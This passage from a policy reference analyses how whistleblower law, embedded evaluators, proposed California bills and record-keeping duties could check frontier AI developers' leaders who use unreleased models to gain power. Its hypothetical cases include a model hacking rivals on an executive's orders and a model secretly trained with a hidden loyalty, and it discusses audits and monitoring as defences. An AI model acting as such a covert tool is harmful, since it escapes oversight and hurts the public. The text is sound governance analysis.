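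The directive protects more people than SB 53 does. It covers contractors, shareholders, directors, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. A worker can go to the authorities without telling the company first. She can go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, or if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent danger to the public or that the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach. If the company then harms her career, it must prove that it had other, justified reasons.

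A breach under the directive includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without violating its wording. A worker might therefore be able to report leaders who try to keep an unreleased model outside the AI Act, for example by running it only in California while using it against people in Europe. But she would have to connect the avoidance to a duty in the act, because the act does not forbid an executive to gain power with a model. If the act covered the model in the hacking case, she could report that the company had failed to assess the risk of cyberattacks or had concealed a serious incident.

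The directive also covers EU competition law, so it would protect a worker who reported that her company was using exclusive contracts to shut out rivals. This doesn't change the result in the market case, because EU law forbids the abuse of a dominant position, and becoming dominant by trading and competing better isn't abuse.

Protection also depends on national law, which can go further than the directive. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act covers reports of criminal offences, including offences committed abroad. If the finance employee worked in Dublin and saw the same invoices, Irish law would probably protect her report of a hacking campaign directed from California.

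Staff in California are in a much worse position if they want to alert the AI Office, because they could be left without effective protection under either EU or California law. They can use the Office's channel, and the directive does not exclude people who live outside the EU. But the directive works through member states' laws and courts, which would have difficulty protecting someone fired in California by an American company. Section 1102.5 covers violations of state, federal and local law, so it would not protect a report that alleged only a breach of the EU's AI Act. SB 53 does not list foreign authorities as recipients of reports.

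The EU's Code of Practice may help indirectly. It lists not retaliating against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks as one sign of a healthy risk culture. The AI Office could ask a signatory why it had fired the researcher, but she could not use the Code to get her job back.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Congress in May 2025. It would protect workers nationwide who report a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. Luskin notes that it would cover independent contractors and former employees, and would set no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage for a danger to qualify.

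According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a worker could make a report under the bill to Congress, the Justice Department or a supervisor. If the company retaliated, she could get her job back and receive twice her lost pay. The bill would also stop companies from using arbitration agreements signed in advance to keep these disputes out of court.

The reference to national security would make the biggest difference in the hidden loyalty case. An employee who discovered the loyalty before the sale could argue that a model secretly loyal to a company executive would endanger national security if the government used it. She would not have to prove fraud or predict a particular disaster. Hacking federal officials would qualify on the same ground, and it would also be a crime. In the market case, an employee would have to argue that one company's lawful wealth threatened national security, and a court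 would probably want evidence of a more specific danger.

In June 2026 the bill was still with the Senate committee that had received it thirteen months earlier, although 22 whistleblower and AI groups supported it (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). That month, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress passes a defence bill every year. The House was also moving slowly on AI. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

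## Outside checks and changes in the law that would reach leadership

Under both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, a developer's leaders control how the company assesses its own risks. If the risk is that those leaders will use an unreleased model to gain power, they are assessing themselves. A risk officer would probably need the chief executive's approval to list the chief executive as a threat.

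The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* defends letting companies design their own risk management on the grounds that they hold much of the technical expertise. That is a good reason to let them choose how to test a model for hacking skill, but not to let them decide whether anyone should monitor the chief executive, because that decision takes no special expertise.

The most useful remedy would be a record of everyone who uses unreleased models, including the leaders. The leaders would not be able to alter it, and someone they cannot dismiss could read it. Outside evaluators now work inside two developers, but they mainly study the models, not the people in charge. Two California bills from December 2026 are mostly about AI that escapes control or improves itself. No proposal deals well with the market case, partly because there are good reasons not to forbid it.

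| Proposal | Market | Hacking | Political campaign | Hidden loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators the company chooses | Unlikely to help | Might find it in logs | Unlikely to help | Might find it |
| Evaluators the state assigns (AB 1) | Unlikely to help | Better chance | Unlikely to help | Better chance |
| Limits on computing for AI research (SB 27) | Could slow the company's lead | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
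| Audits for hidden loyalties | No effect | No effect | No effect | Might find it |
| Sharing capabilities with several parties | Would shrink the advantage | Would help victims defend themselves | Would help opponents respond | Would help others test the model |
| Wider definition of catastrophic risk | Not without covering ordinary business | Would cover it | Not without covering ordinary politics | Would cover some versions |
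| Independent records and reports of use | Would reveal it | Would preserve evidence | Would reveal it | Would reveal the training run |

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such team, from METR, the following month. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment and internal tools. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The evaluators can see this material and publish their conclusions about the risks.

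OpenAI followed in November, naming METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Neither company has announced that its evaluators will examine how its leaders use models. Amodei gave Anthropic's evaluators the job of checking that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess models and the processes that train them. As with the Illinois audits, checking commitments could cover leaders only if the company had made a relevant promise. If Anthropic had promised to log every executive's use of its models, for example, METR could check the logs.

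METR's published work has dealt with other questions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was about agents that act without permission, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That speedup matters for power accumulation because exclusive access to models is worth more in a company whose models do most of its research. But METR could assess it without learning what any executive did with a model.

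Evaluators might still discover the hacking case by accident. An evaluator who searches logs for agents that break into computers without permission would also find an agent that did so on the chief executive's orders, provided the logs included his account. In the hidden loyalty case, an evaluator who reviewed the training process might notice a training run that nobody could explain. Trading and political persuasion would not look like safety incidents, so an evaluator who saw them might have no reason to report them.

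The company's control over publication seriously limits outside assessments. For the October assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is believable for a report about research methods. But records of how an executive used the company's models are also non-public, and a company could easily call them commercially sensitive.

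METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on them. It was also free to state its main conclusions about risk. If METR reported that Anthropic had redacted evidence about its executives, that would alarm readers even without the details. However, METR found it hard to describe some redactions without revealing the redacted content.

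Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR lacks independence and sufficient staff, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

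His point about revocation matters most for misuse by leaders. The best reply is that expelling the evaluators would itself be a public warning. That would deter leaders who still need investors, customers and staff, but it would do less to deter a chief executive who expected to finish within weeks, or who could keep the evaluators and hide one account from them.

State appointment would solve the revocation problem, but the social ties might remain because few people have the expertise. One person who worked on *Trust but Verify* has since joined OES, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI.

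### AB 1 and evaluators whom the state assigns

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December 2026 to strengthen SB 53. According to her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign evaluators to work inside every large frontier developer. A chief executive could not choose the evaluators or remove them for asking difficult questions.

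The bill would also make developers assess each frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally. Leaders could no longer avoid a review by keeping a model's use too limited to count as "extensive" under SB 53. AB 1 would also define a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whereas SB 53 uses revenue. A company that spent that much on models it never sold would therefore count even if it had no revenue.

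OES would gain the power to issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or to make a company disclose information about one. In the hacking case, officials could use such an order to obtain the chief executive's logs, but only if the attack counted as an incident. Bauer-Kahan's summary describes an expansion to cover the summer's loss-of-control incidents, but a model that follows the chief executive's orders is not out of control. The summary does not mention leaders' own use of models or any change to SB 53's condition about human oversight.

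Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, adds that AB 1 would lower the computing threshold for models to 10^25 operations and treat recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, as a catastrophic risk. That could cover leaders who used a model to automate research and widen their lead over competitors. It would not cover the trading in the market case or the persuasion in the political campaign. An independent evaluator would help in the hidden loyalty case, though an executive could wait until after the assessment to train the loyalty into the model.

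Companies have good reason to worry that state evaluators might leak their most valuable secrets, take them to a future employer or lose them to thieves. Better information about unreleased models could also help heads of state, whom Forethought counts among the people most likely to misuse advanced AI. Government examiners already work inside the largest American banks and see customers' accounts and trading positions, under strict confidentiality rules. Those rules don't remove the risk, but bank examinations show that a state can inspect a business closely without publishing its secrets.

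California's legislature has turned down outside checks before, when it dropped SB 53's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the State Assembly's analysis of the bill. AB 1 has stronger support. Mowshowitz reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta formally sponsors it and that the Assembly's speaker is a co-author, and he expects it to pass in a similar form. But the legislature has yet to consider it, and the session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

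### SB 27 and limits on AI research

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on the same day, also with Bonta's sponsorship. The bill, also still a proposal, would directly slow the automation of AI research. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes a cap on the computing power that companies use to build more capable systems. OES could also delay or limit the internal use of models that automate AI research, but only after making formal findings and considering less burdensome options. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill is aimed at the five fastest-moving companies and that OES would adjust the caps every quarter.

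A slower pace would make it harder for one company to build a large lead, so SB 27 might weaken the exclusive access that the market case depends on. But the delay before new models can be used applies to AI research, so a chief executive could apparently still use a new model during that time to trade, hack or plan a political campaign.

The bill's reporting rules may be more useful against leaders than its limits. Each month, a company would have to report how it divided its computing power among reducing risks, doing research and development, and serving customers, subject to independent verification. A company that used its best model mainly to trade with its own money would struggle to fit that work into any of these categories. Its leaders could label it research, but a verifier who compared the label with the work might notice. The reporting rules would not help much with hacking,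 which needs far less computing power.

Capping computing power could hold back useful research and let developers the law doesn't cover catch up. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who writes as Roon worries about limits set as a share of a company's computing power. Such a limit would also favour the biggest companies, since the same share of a larger total allows more research. OES could respond by adjusting the caps. Mowshowitz, whose argument is about AI escaping human control, says self-improving AI may be less than a year away, too close to wait for a better bill. If the only concern is developers accumulating power, verified reports would achieve much of the benefit with fewer drawbacks.

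### Rules that bind the people in charge

Forethought's "AI-Enabled Coups" proposes measures aimed at leaders. One is for developers to set rules on what their models may help with and apply them to everyone, including executives. The model should refuse to help seize power, even if an executive asks. In the hacking case, it would refuse the chief executive's request. The rules could also cover deceptive political campaigns. They would not cover lawful trading unless the company chose to limit its own business, and they would not stop an executive from training a model to ignore them.

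Leaders could still use a "helpful-only" version of the model. Researchers need such versions, so a company can't simply delete them, but it could limit them to named projects and require two people from different departments to approve each use. A chief executive might overrule both approvers, but they would know and either could report it.

Forethought also recommends keeping records of how people use the models. This would help in all four cases if the records included training runs and the leaders could not edit them. Executives would fairly object that their requests to a model contain merger plans, legal advice and complaints about staff, which is a reason to restrict who reads the records rather than to stop keeping them. An independent custodian could store them and open them only after an alert or a court order. Similarly, American rules already require brokers to preserve their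 staff's business communications, including those of senior managers.

Audits for hidden loyalties address only one case, a model that secretly favours someone. Independent experts would examine the model and its training data for signs of this. The methods are immature, so a clean result might falsely reassure a government that had bought a compromised model. An unreliable audit could still be useful, because an executive who fears one has to involve more people or take more risks. A record of who ordered each training run would support the audit and would not require better detection methods.

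Sharing capabilities is the only Forethought proposal that would directly reduce the advantage in the market case. If several independent parties could use models as strong as the leaders' own, rivals could trade against the company, intended victims could strengthen their networks, and opposing campaigners could expose false messages.

A model that can find thousands of software flaws becomes more dangerous as more people get it, and companies would invest less in better models if they had to hand them to competitors. But Forethought's idea does not require general release. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with selected partners before the public got a model of that class, so a developer can share a dangerous model without releasing it to everyone. However, if the developer's leaders select the partners, they can leave out anyone who might use the model to check them.

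### Changing the definition of catastrophic risk

California could also amend SB 53 to cover harm from a model that acts on the orders of a developer's leaders, whether or not they supervise it. This would include the hacking case without making developers responsible for every hacker who gets help from a chatbot. Concern about such broad responsibility probably led legislators to remove assisted cyberattacks from the bill in 2025.

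The political campaign would remain outside the definition because it kills nobody and destroys no property. To include it, the legislature would have to drop the minimum amount of harm and refer to something like political or economic dominance. But nearly every business tries to beat its competitors and influence the officials who regulate it, so a developer would have to assess the success of its own business plan as a "catastrophic risk." A court would also probably ask whether the rule burdened political speech that the First Amendment protects.

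Only a new statute can change SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which California's annual review does not cover. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions it does review. Earlier versions of the bill directed it to make rules on the law's scope, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*. ARI criticises SB 53 for being so hard to update, but there is a case for leaving the meaning of catastrophic risk to legislators, because a wide definition could expose ordinary business and politics to an agency's judgement.

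### A duty to report who uses unreleased models

A reporting duty could avoid the problem of defining dominance by asking about access and use, whatever the leaders' aims. The following sample clause is this reference's own and does not come from any bill:

> A large frontier developer shall keep a complete record of who uses each unreleased frontier model, including directors, executives and controlling owners, and of who orders each training run that changes one. An independent custodian shall hold the record. Every three months the developer shall confidentially report to the Office of Emergency Services (1) how many people can use each model, (2) the main purposes of any substantial use, and (3) every exemption from logging or monitoring, and who approved it. An unreleased model includes any version of a released model that customers cannot obtain.

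The last sentence covers "helpful-only" versions, which would otherwise escape because the public can buy a restricted version of the same model.

In the market case, the company would have to report that it was using its best model to trade and to enter other industries. OES could learn this within three months, while the company was still far from earning $20 billion. The clause is much less intrusive than a wider definition of catastrophic risk, in that it would not make the trading illegal or require anyone to stop it.

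The reporting requirement may still be too broad. Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund firm, has earned tens of billions of dollars with secret trading models, and no AI safety law requires it to explain them. A frontier developer could reasonably ask why it should report the same activity because its model is also good at chemistry and hacking. But a general model lets a company move quickly from one field to another, and only a few companies have one. This justifies asking more of them than of a hedge fund, though it doesn't make their trading suspicious.

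The duty to report purposes also creates a risk. If officials knew that a developer was about to enter the drug business, they could trade shares on that information or warn a competitor. Reporting broad categories such as "financial trading" or "drug design" would reveal less than reporting prompts and results, and confidentiality rules could carry heavy penalties. But a hacker who broke into OES would ignore those rules, so short reports are safest.

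The list of purposes is the most intrusive of the three items and the only one that would reveal the market case or the political campaign. A legislature worried about trade secrets could leave it out and require only the number of users and the exemptions from monitoring. Those two items would still reveal exclusive access and missing logs, which should concern officials whatever the leaders are doing. This shorter version is easier to justify, but it would not alert officials to a company that made very profitable trades and logged them openly.

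A chief executive who was hacking his rivals would not report it under any version of the clause. The clause would still help, because the custodian would hold the evidence and because a false report would be a violation that an employee could disclose without proving a catastrophe. The executive could try to run the model outside the recording system. SB 27's verified figures on computing power might expose a large secret operation, but probably not a small one.

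### Whether existing law is enough

Some people will think none of this belongs in AI law because criminal law already punishes hacking and fraud. It can send the executive to prison, while SB 53 can only fine his company. Prosecutors can obtain search warrants, and they don't have to prove that a model acted alone. A special rule for AI developers could also punish success that antitrust law deliberately permits because customers usually benefit from it.

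Company law offers another check. Executives and directors owe a duty of loyalty to the company, so an executive who secretly trained its model to favour him would be betraying the company as well as its customers. Shareholders can ask to see certain records and sue on the company's behalf. These tools suit the hidden loyalty case fairly well, but they are of little use in the market case, where the shareholders are $20 billion richer, or against an owner who holds most of the shares.

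Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Directors of such a company must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, so a member of the public who feared the company's power could not.

The argument for relying on existing law is strong on what should be illegal. The hacking case needs no new offence, and a government could use a vague crime of accumulating power to punish a company that opposed it. The argument is weaker on timing and evidence. Antitrust authorities review large mergers in advance, but a company that grows by using its own model has no merger to report. Police investigate a hack after someone notices it and can trace it. Punishment deters people only if they expect the authorities to remain able to punish them, and leaders who had installed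 friendly officials might not expect that.

Record-keeping would make existing law more effective against both problems, without requiring a new theory of catastrophic risk. A prosecutor could use the log to show who ordered an attack, a shareholder could use it to prove disloyalty, and an antitrust official could use it to learn how a company had entered five industries in a year.

If a developer became too powerful through honest trading or lawful influence, the natural responses would be changes to tax, competition or campaign finance law that applied to every company of that size. Legislators could not easily make those changes in a few months, so it would help them to learn early that a company had such an advantage, even if they had no reason to accuse it of wrongdoing.
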